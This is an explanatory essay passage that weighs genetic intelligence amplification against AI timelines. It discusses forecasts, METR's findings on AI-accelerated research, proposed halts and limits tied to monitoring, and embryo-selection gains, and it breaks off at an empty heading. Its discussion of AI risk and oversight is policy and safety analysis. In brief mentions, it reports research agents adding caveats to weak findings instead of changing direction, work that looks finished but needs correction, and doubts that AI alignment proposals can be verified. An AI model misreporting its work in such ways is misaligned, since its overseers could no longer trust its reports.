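The present population gives limited support to this hope. If IQ follows the normal curve, roughly 11 million people are above 145, and as a commenter on the sequel pointed out, almost none of them work on the risks of AI. The commenter concluded that intelligence does little for strategic competence, meaning the ability to notice which problems matter most and act on them. Benson-Tilsen replied that whether it does is probably the most important open question in the case for amplification. Most of the 11 million may never have studied the subject, so their inaction is weak evidence about what a much cleverer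 person would conclude after studying it. Even a researcher who understands and fears the danger may keep building AI, believing that a less careful rival would otherwise build it first.

Benson-Tilsen also hopes that abundance will weaken the motive to build AI. AI companies justify their work by promising cures for disease, cheap energy and new technology. If millions of amplified scientists were already providing these things, the public would have less reason to accept the risk of AI. In *FAQ Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help* (2026), Benson-Tilsen suggests that even a credible plan for amplification might have some of this effect. Benson-Tilsen presumes the effect would not be very large, because many people who build AI want money, power or status and would find another justification.

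Companies would still want AI even if amplification made brilliant employees plentiful, because copies of an AI need no sleep or salary. The benefits of genetic amplification would also come late, so someone who has cancer now may prefer to take a chance on AI over waiting 40 years for amplified scientists to find a cure.

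## The view that general AI will come first

In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky gave an early version of the argument that amplified people will arrive too late to matter. He asked whether the amplification route was possible before asking whether it was desirable, because people easily become attached to options they don't have.

### The 747 and the bird

Yudkowsky deliberately chose an extreme case in which, before anyone has built an AI, scientists scan a human brain into a computer neuron by neuron and then upgrade the copy until it far surpasses any human. He thought this order of events very unlikely, for the following reasons.

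1. Running the copy takes more computing power than the brain itself has, because the program must reproduce every accident of biology that affects how the brain processes information.
2. Scanners good enough to make the copy would already have given researchers years of detailed pictures of neural circuits, from which they could learn how the brain works.
3. Upgrading the copy requires still more knowledge, including what the brain's high-level functions are and how they contribute to intelligence.
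4. An AI needs only part of that computing power and knowledge, so someone would probably build one along the way.

He compared the choice to one between building a Boeing 747 and either enlarging a bird to the same size or grafting jet engines onto it. Building the 747 is hard, but it is easier than modifying the bird. Although the bird can already fly, nobody could enlarge it successfully without a theory of flight. It would be easier to build the 747 first and then use it to upgrade the bird. On this view, amplification might come after AI and with its help.

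The argument is strong against brain emulation but much weaker against genetic methods. As Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* (2014), embryo selection needs only a lot of data on which genetic variants go with higher intelligence, not an understanding of how genes build a brain. Farmers similarly bred larger chickens without a theory of growth. The case against genetic amplification must therefore be based on how long it takes.

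AI has also needed less theory than Yudkowsky expected. Developers now train large networks on data and often cannot explain how the networks reach their answers. In his analogy, they are building the aircraft without having worked out the aerodynamics. He may still be right that general AI will come first.

Yudkowsky saw little value in methods that cannot produce a mind beyond the present human range. Caffeine may make some people sharper, but it won't make anyone substantially smarter than Einstein. He argued that it might be better to find an extremely smart living person to work on the problem. This assumes that such people are easy to recruit, yet almost none of the roughly 11 million people with IQs above 145 work on AI risk. More people at the top of the existing range could still help a field that depends on a few exceptional minds.

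He also expected delays. Regulators might refuse to approve experiments on people, and even geniuses take years to learn their field. Yudkowsky cited a "ten-year rule" that nobody reaches outstanding performance in mathematics, music or competitive tennis without at least ten years of effort. Mozart composed as a small child but did not write outstanding symphonies until he was about 17. Amplified adults might learn faster, but they would still begin AI safety research as novices.

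Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should postpone work on safe AI in the hope that amplified people would do it better. Waiting could be fatal if AI is easier than amplification, and starting early does no harm if AI is much harder. He was not very confident that AI was the easier or safer route, and wrote that he might change jobs if a better method of amplification appeared.

### Bostrom's ranking of the routes

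Bostrom compared five routes to superintelligence and also expected machines to win, though he was more optimistic than Yudkowsky about biology.

| Route | Bostrom's judgement in 2014 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Could plausibly get there first | Highest potential, but an unknown number of obstacles |
| Whole brain emulation | Likely to work eventually, but AI would probably come first | Partial emulations could lead to brain-inspired AI |
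| Genetic amplification | Clearly feasible, but slow and limited to weaker forms of superintelligence | Each generation has to grow up |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Unlikely to produce superintelligence | The brain is limited by how fast it can make sense of data, not how fast it receives it |
| Better networks and organisations | Might produce a weak form in the long run | Progress is continuous, but the gains may be narrow |

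He thought biological intelligence had a lower ceiling than machine intelligence, partly because neurons are slow. Even the transistors of 2014 operated ten million times faster. Genetic amplification might still produce a population whose average member was smarter than anyone who had ever lived, but machines could eventually go much further.

Bostrom estimated that it would take five to ten years to collect enough genetic data, ten years for many parents to adopt the method, and 20 to 25 years for the children to become productive. The total is 35 to 45 years, so counting from 2014, the method would begin to have a large effect on society between about 2049 and 2059.

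In his 2014 article for The Conversation, Bostrom cited a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2050. He said he had no strong opinion about the date himself, and that it could be much sooner or much later. If the survey was right, there was a substantial chance that amplified people would grow up before general AI arrived. Bostrom added that amplified people might still build it if ordinary people somehow proved unable to.

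### AI progress by December 2026

The case for AI coming first is much stronger now than it was in 2014. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and in November AI helped find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Both problems had defeated some of the cleverest people alive. However, mathematics has an unusually clear test of success, because proofs can be checked, and much other research has no equivalent.

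AI is also doing more of the research that leads to better AI. In September OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the success rate of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours.

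Agents' success rates varied widely by type of work, from 79 per cent at monitoring training runs to 35 per cent at launching them and 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that agents still struggle to plan experiments and exercise research judgement, and that work they appear to have finished may need substantial correction.

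Agents showed similar weaknesses in a test of open-ended research. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, researchers gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The people who wrote those two papers rejected both attempts. The agents had proposed some impressive ideas but dropped them after testing them on poor data, and they added caveats to weak findings instead of changing direction. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the attempts and may have preferred their own approach.

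The pace of AI progress is a more direct measure of AI's contribution. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating research at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average.

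The gap between 12 and 1.9 suggests that staff overestimated the benefit, that other parts of the research held them back, or that the newest model had not yet had time to show its full effect. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks from the published report, so outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusion.

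METR's findings led the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to make its predicted dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By their definition, this happens when a company would rather use AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a level of ability close to general AI.

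Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The methods agree less than they seem to, because several use the same recent evidence of acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's own model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of AI speeding up progress as much as METR's figures imply. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent and worries that some people are overreacting.

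The group's forecasts have moved in both directions. Its original scenario, published in April 2025, had superintelligence arriving in 2027. The Independent reported in *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* that the group moved its forecast to 2034 at the end of 2025. By the time of the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The November update then shortened the forecasts again.

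These swings matter a great deal to anyone preparing for AI, but they hardly affect whether it would arrive before genetically amplified adults. A child conceived with amplified genes in 2027 would turn 20 in about 2048. Even if superintelligence arrived in 2034, the later of the two forecasts, that child would still be at primary school. Amplified adults would come first only if that forecast were too early by about 14 years, or by more if they needed time to train.

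### Vinge's window

Vinge's forecast that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030 has held up better than the survey Bostrom cited, whose respondents gave even odds that human-level AI would not arrive until after 2050. Greater-than-human intelligence did not arrive before 2005, and if the AI Futures Project is right, it will arrive before 2030.

One success would be weak evidence that such forecasts are reliable. In *SRG 4*, one commenter recalled a finding that most experts who make public predictions say human-level AI is 15 to 20 years away, no matter when they make the prediction. Another pointed to a survey from the 1970s in which most computer scientists correctly expected no human-level AI by 2014. The people who publish predictions may be more optimistic than their colleagues.

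Vinge may also have been right about the date but wrong that amplifying human intelligence would be easier than building AI. His forecast relied on hardware growth, which has helped machines the most and has not shortened the time children take to grow up.

### Whether amplification could still arrive in time

Benson-Tilsen replies that nobody should be more than about 80 per cent confident that general AI will arrive within 15 years. In Benson-Tilsen's view, current systems get most of their abilities from the human work they learned from, and they still need far more examples than people do and struggle to form good new concepts. Benson-Tilsen also argues that AI mainly speeds up coding, which is not what holds back the most important research.

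The evidence from 2026 weakens both arguments. AI has found proofs that no human had written, so it can do more than reproduce existing solutions. METR measured an acceleration in the abilities of finished models, which faster coding alone would not guarantee. The rejected papers, however, support Benson-Tilsen's doubts about open-ended work. They leave some chance that progress will stall for decades, but arguing that a stall is likely now takes more than pointing to the usual uncertainty of forecasting.

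Benson-Tilsen argues for starting work on amplification anyway, even if a stall is unlikely. Suppose general AI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year if it has not already arrived. The chance that it has still not arrived is 0.95<sup>40</sup>, or 12.9 per cent, after 40 years and 7.7 per cent after 50. If amplified people could remove the danger once they were ready, having them ready in 40 years instead of 50 would cut the total risk by about 5 percentage points. With a 10 per cent chance each year, the reduction would be about 1 point.

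Recent forecasts suggest that even 10 per cent a year is low for the near future, but the argument still holds if AI might meet a lasting obstacle. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance of general AI within a few years and a 20 per cent chance that present methods stall, after which the chance of general AI is 5 per cent a year. Bringing amplification forward by ten years would then reduce the risk by about 1 point (20 per cent of 5 points). If the chance of a stall were only 5 per cent, the reduction would be about a quarter of a point.

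These figures favor amplification because they are based on the assumptions that general AI would be disastrous without amplified people and that amplified people would certainly prevent the disaster. Amplified people might instead help AI researchers overcome the obstacle that had caused the stall. Even so, a small reduction in risk could justify some spending, since very few people work on amplification. Benson-Tilsen asks whether someone would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the third working to speed up amplification.

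Amplifying adults' intelligence would avoid waiting for a new generation to grow up, but Benson-Tilsen expects it to take decades too unless a government or a very rich donor funds a huge programme. Each experiment could take months or years and might produce only one useful result. Nobody yet has a method likely to work, so researchers would probably need many experiments, one after another.

An agreed halt to AI development could do more to change whether general AI comes before amplified human intelligence than any plausible speed-up of amplification. The AI Futures forecasts explicitly assume no substantial slowdown, and Lifland and colleagues want the whole industry to pause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary global slowdown. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while US President Donald Trump and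 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed.

The evidence that makes amplification look too slow has also strengthened the case for a halt. For amplification to come first, though, the halt would have to last about two decades from the birth of the first strongly amplified children, and longer if the method were not ready when the halt began. Benson-Tilsen reckons that during such a halt, bringing amplification forward by a year would be worth as much as extending the halt by a year.

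## The view that amplified people would make the future safer

In his 2014 article for The Conversation, Bostrom accepted that amplification would bring general AI sooner but still recommended it, calling it perhaps the most attractive path to machine superintelligence. He had in mind genetic engineering together with better institutions, which would make humanity wiser as a group. He thought it would be worth having superintelligence arrive somewhat earlier if more competent people oversaw its arrival, though he did not say how many years earlier he would accept. He also urged some of the best living mathematicians to start work at once on keeping superintelligence safe, rather than wait for an amplified generation.

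### Why safety might need more intelligence than danger does

Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 1* contains the fullest argument for this view. Benson-Tilsen thinks building an AI that wreaks havoc takes fewer good ideas than building one that benefits humanity, so more brainpower should help the good projects most. In the same way, anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but helping the patient requires knowing where and how to cut and what care to give afterwards. It is also much easier to pile up nuclear material until it melts down than to get usable power from it.

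People who only want a powerful AI can learn from many failures, but those who want a safe one may get a single try, if a mistake would kill everyone. They would have to work out the answer in advance, which depends more on intelligence than trial and error does.

But if safe AI needs more ideas than unsafe AI, it will probably take longer. Extra intelligence could make alignment possible, but unsafe AI could still come first. Whether that counts as progress depends on how hopeless alignment is today.

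In 2013 Muehlhauser set out a version of the argument in which perhaps only a large team of people with IQs above 200 could build safe AI, while people with IQs between 130 and 170 could build unsafe AI given a few more decades, a lot of computing power and some trial and error. On the normal curve, about one person in 76 billion scores above 200, so such a team could exist only if somebody created it. In that case the present world has no chance of building safe AI, and amplification would be worth trying even if it hastened general AI.

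Muehlhauser didn't believe the premise. He thought that if the 130-to-170 group failed to solve alignment even without a race, it would probably be because they lacked rationality and philosophical skill, and he was not confident that either keeps improving much above an IQ of 140. He accepted that amplification might make AI development depend more on its designers' understanding and less on hardware, as Bostrom wanted, but he expected the effect to be too small to matter.

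Benson-Tilsen also expects a richer and less strained society to be safer. Governments would have more capacity to watch AI research and negotiate treaties, and gifted children might find more friends like themselves. Benson-Tilsen suspects that some of today's AI researchers chose the field because school stifled or isolated them and they learned to prefer projects they could pursue alone, but admits the share could be 4 per cent or 40 per cent. The evidence offered that abundance improves behaviour is centuries of longer lives, more generous welfare and less war, though the same centuries also produced nuclear weapons and the AI industry.

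One objection is that many amplified people would join that industry. Benson-Tilsen replies that this objection describes an existing fault in society, and that fixing that fault will take more intelligence. The reply works only if someone fixes what draws clever people into the industry before it recruits the first amplified generation. Otherwise, amplification will have made the fault worse.

### The reversal test

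Benson-Tilsen's shortest argument borrows a test that Bostrom devised with the philosopher Toby Ord. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) suspected that many people oppose amplification mainly because of status quo bias, a preference for whatever already exists. In one study they cite, researchers asked two groups of Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 per cent of the customers with reliable service preferred the combination they already had, and under 6 per cent preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group received. Among customers with unreliable service, 58 per cent preferred to keep it, and under 6 per cent preferred the first group's service.

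Applied to the risk from AI, the test runs as follows.

1. Ask whether making people less intelligent would lower the risk.
2. If it would not, then anyone who thinks that more intelligence would raise the risk must believe that today's level is the safest, or at least safer than the levels just above and below it.
3. Intelligence could take many values, and few of them can be the safest. It would be a surprising coincidence if humanity happened to have one of those.
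4. So the person must explain the coincidence. If they cannot, they should suspect that they simply prefer the status quo.

Evolution sometimes explains why a trait is already close to its best level. It probably brought the human heart close to the best size for the body, because people with worse hearts died sooner. Bostrom and Ord deny that intelligence is similar. Evolution favored whatever left the most descendants in a world without writing, which is not necessarily what is best for a society that builds dangerous technology.

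People might also object to the drawbacks of the transition itself. In response, Bostrom and Ord imagine that a poison enters the water supply and will cause everyone mild brain damage. Doctors offer a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the harm, and nearly everyone would agree to take it. Years later the poison begins to disappear, so people will gradually become cleverer than they were before the poisoning. Almost nobody would want to put more poison in the water to prevent this. The result is the same as if people had taken the therapy without any poisoning, so anyone who welcomes this gain in intelligence should have a good reason for rejecting the therapy on its own.

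The test is weaker against fears about AI than against general unease about amplification, because a critic can answer yes at the first step on the grounds that a less intelligent humanity might take far longer to build general AI, or never build it. Benson-Tilsen answers no without giving an argument, but Muehlhauser had some reason to answer yes, since he leaned towards thinking that slower economic growth would make safe AI more likely. Bostrom and Ord allow for critics who answer yes. They note that the philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement, seems to want parents to have less influence over their children's traits than they have now, so his view may pass the test.

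Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that the test is less conclusive for very large changes. Suppose the safest average IQ were 110. Raising the average from 100 to 105 would then make the world safer, but raising it to 150 might leave it more dangerous than before. The test therefore supports weak amplification better than strong amplification, which is the kind that advocates of amplification want. The philosopher Steve Clarke (2016) argued more generally that defenders of the status quo can meet the burden of proof in a way that Bostrom and Ord missed, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they thought.

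### Institutions adapted to today's people

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen offers a possible explanation for the coincidence. Laws, professions and social norms have had a long time to adjust to people of roughly today's intelligence, and whatever ability society has to control dangerous technology depends on that adjustment. A fast rise or fall in intelligence would upset it. Today's level could then be the safest just because institutions have adapted to it.

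Bostrom and Ord discuss disruptions of this kind, such as having to rewrite school curricula and tax codes, and reply that they would happen once while the benefits would be permanent. That reply is fair for tax codes but less convincing for general AI, because a society that lost control of dangerous research for only ten years might not survive to enjoy the benefits.

The story of the poisoned water is also inconclusive. As the poison fades, everyone, including regulators, becomes a little cleverer at about the same pace. Genetic amplification would instead produce some very clever 25-year-olds, supervised by officials who would mostly be too old to have benefited. But society would have about twenty years from the first births to prepare, which is more notice than it has had of most new technologies. The strength of the objection depends on whether governments would use those years, and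 their record on AI is not encouraging.

### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Benson-Tilsen's first reason for believing that amplification helps is that Yudkowsky believes it. Yudkowsky did not always believe this. In 2008 he thought that AI would probably come first, that amplified people might go mad, and that nobody should put off work on safe AI in the hope that smarter people would do it.

By 2023 Yudkowsky had given up on ordinary researchers solving the problem in the time available. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, his essay for *Time*, called for a worldwide end to large training runs and a limit on the computing power anyone could use, with no exemption for governments or armies. He wanted to exempt AI that worked only on biology and had not learned from internet text, but would drop the idea if it complicated matters. He later linked this exemption to amplification, which he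 thought had a chance of going right, unlike building an extremely clever AI. He doubted there would be time for genetically engineered people to grow up.

In a remark that appears in *Upgrading the AI Safety Community*, Yudkowsky guessed that even with a hundred more years, unamplified researchers would settle on an answer that merely sounded right, and everyone would die as a result. He worries about researchers' judgement as much as their inventiveness. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, compares today's researchers with alchemists, who sincerely believed they were close to making gold and could not tell that they were wrong. Most sciences survive such errors because experiments eventually expose them. Einstein, by contrast, found general relativity from a few early hints, long before satellite clocks could confirm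 it. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein would notice their own rationalisations and expect an idea to work only when it would.

*Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page that invites biologists and funders to get in touch, says amplified people would be useful even if they could not solve alignment. It suggests that they might also be better at designing treaties, professional rules and government policies.

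Yudkowsky still expects AI to beat amplification in a race, but he has changed his mind about whether unamplified people could solve alignment, so he now wants to stop the race. He and Soares are less sure of the remedy than of the danger. They say it is very uncertain whether amplification would work, but consider it the most promising of several options to pursue during a halt. They want to co-operate with people who support a halt but dislike amplification.

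Yudkowsky and Soares's plan leaves a problem unsolved, because ordinary politicians would have to decide when the amplified researchers had succeeded and the halt could end. If ordinary people cannot tell a real solution from a merely plausible one, they would have to rely on the researchers' honesty and judgement. Yudkowsky and Soares object to letting AI do alignment research partly because nobody could verify its proposals. They consider humans safer to trust because humans share basic motives and can often tell which other people are kind, so their case depends on the researchers' character at least as much as on their intelligence.

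### How long a halt would have to last

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the plan requires a long delay. They write that amplified researchers would need "years or decades" for alignment itself, and that making people smarter than Einstein would not keep us from dying in 2028 or 2032. The plan could not run alongside an AI race, even if today's AI sped up the biology.

In the discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen guessed that $200 million to $1 billion might produce a method of strong genetic amplification within five or ten years. If the method took five years, the first children would turn 20 after 25 years, and ten more years of research would bring the halt to 35 years. If the method took ten years and the research thirty, the halt would last 60 years. Another participant, who called the figure a wild guess, thought that amplification alone would take about 50 years, because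 regulators would want to see one lightly modified generation grow up healthy before allowing larger changes.

These figures overlap with Muehlhauser's estimate for unamplified researchers. If he was right that they could solve alignment in 50 to 150 years, a halt long enough for amplification might give them nearly enough time to solve it without amplification. Amplification is essential only if something like Yudkowsky's guess about the hundred years is correct. There is little evidence for either figure, since nobody knows how much work on alignment remains.

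A long halt would also become harder to enforce each year. As training methods improve, developers need less computing power to build the same AI, so Yudkowsky proposed to keep lowering the limit on how much they can use. Amplified people would probably discover better methods faster, some of them by accident, so the limit would have to fall faster too.

### Proposals to limit AI in late 2026

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, called for common rules on how far AI may surpass people. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems, and that the first threshold would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

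NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that the limits on AI could rise "as human capabilities grow". Under that rule, developers would be allowed to build smarter AI if people were amplified. The gap between people and machines might stay the same, but it would widen for anyone who had not been amplified.

The proposal does not set a length of time. Altman and Brockman built on a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wanted developers to stay below an agreed limit until they reached a milestone in monitoring AI. Developers would measure progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Pachocki did not say exactly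 what the milestone is or who would verify it. His example of a milestone was a successor to the tools that now check a model's written reasoning. Developers might produce one in a year or fail for decades, but they would have no reason to wait for a generation of children to grow up.

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has discussed more specific delays, all of them short. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as believing that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes his later proposals for legislation, which include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its own next model by at least six weeks. Amodei rejects a full halt as "both infeasible and undesirable",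 because authoritarian states might build AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely.

Governments have agreed on less than a halt. Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has asked member states to develop a global framework for managing AI risk within a year, with independent oversight. Such a framework could eventually include a halt, but Guterres did not ask for one. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that the agreement President Trump reached with leading executives in September relies mainly on companies regulating themselves.

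The one proposal that would clearly last long enough is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented to the US Congress in September. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), it would ban superintelligence permanently, pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of AI companies support the bill, but it has little chance of passing in the present Congress. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* notes that the day before they presented it, Trump told the UN that the United States would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in".

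Even if the bill passed, it would not carry out Yudkowsky and Soares's plan. An American law cannot stop work in other countries. The bill would also forbid the aligned superintelligence that amplified researchers are eventually supposed to build, so Congress would have to repeal the ban once the researchers were ready.

### Open and restricted access

Amplification that only alignment researchers could use would speed up their work without helping the rest of AI research, removing much of the danger of losing the race. Muehlhauser considered this in 2013 and thought keeping a powerful method secret would be extremely hard. He could imagine an exception if a method carried, say, a 10 per cent chance of cancer, because a few people devoted to safe AI might accept the risk while most other researchers refused. This would depend on the safety researchers being much more willing to sacrifice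 themselves than their rivals, some of whom are also very ambitious.

Genetic methods make restriction even harder, because they amplify children who have not yet chosen a career. A reader replying to Muehlhauser suggested that people concerned about AI could adopt the technology early and raise their children to care about the problem. But the children might choose another field, such as music, or do the wrong kind of AI research. Benson-Tilsen says one danger of amplification is that parents may enlist their future children in a cause, since such parents may also pass on recklessness and overconfidence.

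Benson-Tilsen objects to restriction mainly on moral and political grounds. It would be wrong to withhold a great benefit from most people, and those left out would have good reason to resist, which would cause serious conflict. Parents already use embryo screening to lower their children's risk of disease, and a government could hardly reserve the same technology for one profession. Benson-Tilsen adds that the case for amplification is harder to defend under open access. If amplification still lowers the risk when anyone can have it, the argument for it does not depend on picking the right people.

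Benson-Tilsen also thinks open access would help societies restrain people who try to build dangerous AI. Most people do not want anyone to build it, and societies usually rely on such majorities to enforce their rules. A small group with sole access to amplification might escape that restraint, or rule-breakers might capture the technology, whereas open access would make the majority more capable too. The argument is persuasive where many people acting together can stop one offender, as with fraud or most violence, but less so for engineered diseases or exploratory AI research, where an offender may need to succeed only once.

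Bostrom and Ord also apply their test to unequal access. They ask critics who think the world would be worse if only the rich could afford amplification whether it would be better if the rich suffered slight brain damage. A critic who says no again has to explain why the present intelligence of the rich is best for everybody. Bostrom and Ord also ask whether, when only elites had schools, it would have been better to teach nobody to read. They would still prefer to make amplification affordable through public health care. Their question is about overall benefit, though, and a critic who fears that the rich would use amplification to rule everyone else could consistently welcome a small reduction in the abilities of the rich.

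Yudkowsky and Soares describe a "crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses" who would guide the world through the transition to superintelligence. Choosing such a team does not require limiting who may be amplified, although the description seems to favor restriction. A government could control who builds superintelligence by licensing the work and controlling the computers, as it would have to do during a halt anyway. The safety of open access to amplification therefore depends on the halt. While the halt holds, an amplified person who wants to build a dangerous AI lacks the chips to train it, but if it fails, the people racing to build one can also use every gain in intelligence.

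## How far and how soon genetics could raise intelligence

Most hopes and fears about amplification concern gains of 30 IQ points or more. Embryo screening, the genetic method that parents can already buy, gives much less. According to NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026), companies say they have scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents and helped produce dozens, possibly hundreds, of babies this way. A gain of 30 points would require techniques that so far work only in animals, or not at all.

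### How embryo selection works

Embryo selection adds two steps to fertility treatment with genetic testing.

1. A woman takes hormones that ripen many eggs at once, and a doctor collects them.
2. A laboratory fertilises the eggs and grows the embryos for five or six days.
3. Technicians take a few cells from each embryo, copy the DNA and read its sequence.
4. A computer predicts traits from the sequence.
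5. The parents take the predictions into account when they choose an embryo to transfer to the womb.

Testing for a single harmful mutation is comparatively simple. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, gives the example of sickle cell anaemia, which comes from a specific mutation in one gene. Differences in intelligence among healthy people come from thousands of variants, each with a tiny effect, so companies add these up in a polygenic score.

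To build the score, researchers compare the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people and estimate how much each variant raises or lowers the test result. They then multiply each variant's estimated effect by the number of copies a person carries (zero, one or two) and add up the products to get that person's score.

### The expected gain

If a couple picks the embryo with the highest score, the average gain over picking at random is

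gain = *m*(*n*) × *s*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of predicted IQ among the couple's embryos, and *m*(*n*) is the average of the best of *n* random draws from a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. This is 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. It rises slowly because a new embryo rarely beats all the earlier ones (the hundredth has a 1 in 100 chance).

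The spread *s* depends on how well the score predicts IQ. Suppose it explains a share *R*² of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) in the whole population. Only about half of the genetic variance lies among the children of one couple, because the rest consists of differences between families. The spread among embryos is therefore

*s* = 15 × √(*R*² / 2)

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, assumed a spread of 7.5 points and calculated an average gain of 4.2 points from choosing the best of two embryos and 11.5 from the best of ten. By the formula, a spread that large requires a score that explains half of the variance in IQ, which would mean knowing nearly all the variants that matter. A score that explains 10 per cent of the variance has a spread of about 3.4 and gives a gain of about 5 points from the best of ten.

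The strongest published score explains 16.4 per cent of the variance in a short reasoning test taken by volunteers in UK Biobank, a British research database. Using that figure unadjusted in the formula would exaggerate the gain, because parents who carry favourable variants also tend to have more education and money, which help their children whichever variants they inherit. Siblings share those advantages, so companies have to check their scores by comparing brothers and sisters, as Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains.

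The UK Biobank score was tested in this way on 4,642 pairs of siblings. Among unrelated people, a difference of one standard deviation in the score predicted a difference of 0.406 standard deviations in the test result. Within families it predicted 0.355. The standard deviation of predicted IQ among embryos from the same parents is then 15 × 0.355 × √½, or about 3.8 points, and choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would gain 5.8 points on average.

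The figure may be too low. The test has only 13 questions, and people who take it twice often get different results, which makes the link between genes and ability look weaker than it is. A standard correction for this raises the gain from ten embryos to about 7.3 points, and it seems appropriate because parents presumably care about ability more than luck on a short test. But the developers sell the genetic score and have not published the full method, so outsiders can't confirm the 16.4 per cent. A weaker score that the developers built from public data held up within families in much the same way, which is some reassurance.

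| Score | Spread among embryos | Best of 2 | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains 5% of variance | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 7.7 |
| Explains 10% of variance | 3.4 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 | 10.9 |
| Best published score, within families | 3.8 | 2.1 | 4.4 | 5.8 | 9.4 | 12.2 |
| Same score, corrected for test error | 4.8 | 2.7 | 5.5 | 7.3 | 11.9 | 15.4 |
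| Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | 7.5 | 4.2 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 | 24.3 |

Even with near-complete genetic knowledge, selecting once from 1,000 embryos would raise intelligence by less than 30 IQ points. A 30-point gain would take about 20,000 embryos with that knowledge, and nearly five billion with the present genetic score.

Real couples would usually gain less than the table suggests. Many get fewer than ten usable embryos, and the best one may not produce a baby. If each transfer has an even chance of success and couples transfer the highest-scoring embryos first, the average gain from ten embryos falls from 7.3 points to 5.3. Scores also predict less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the volunteers. The UK Biobank score kept about 66 per cent of its strength among African Americans and 59 per cent among East Asian Americans, although the East Asian sample had only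 136 people. At 59 per cent, the 7.3-point gain would fall to 4.3.

Parents may also care about traits other than IQ. In *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, Jonathan Anomaly of the screening company Herasight discusses why most parents do not just choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ. A couple who gave equal weight to IQ and an unrelated health score would get, in each, about 70 per cent of the gain possible from selecting for that one alone.

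### What companies claim and how geneticists answer

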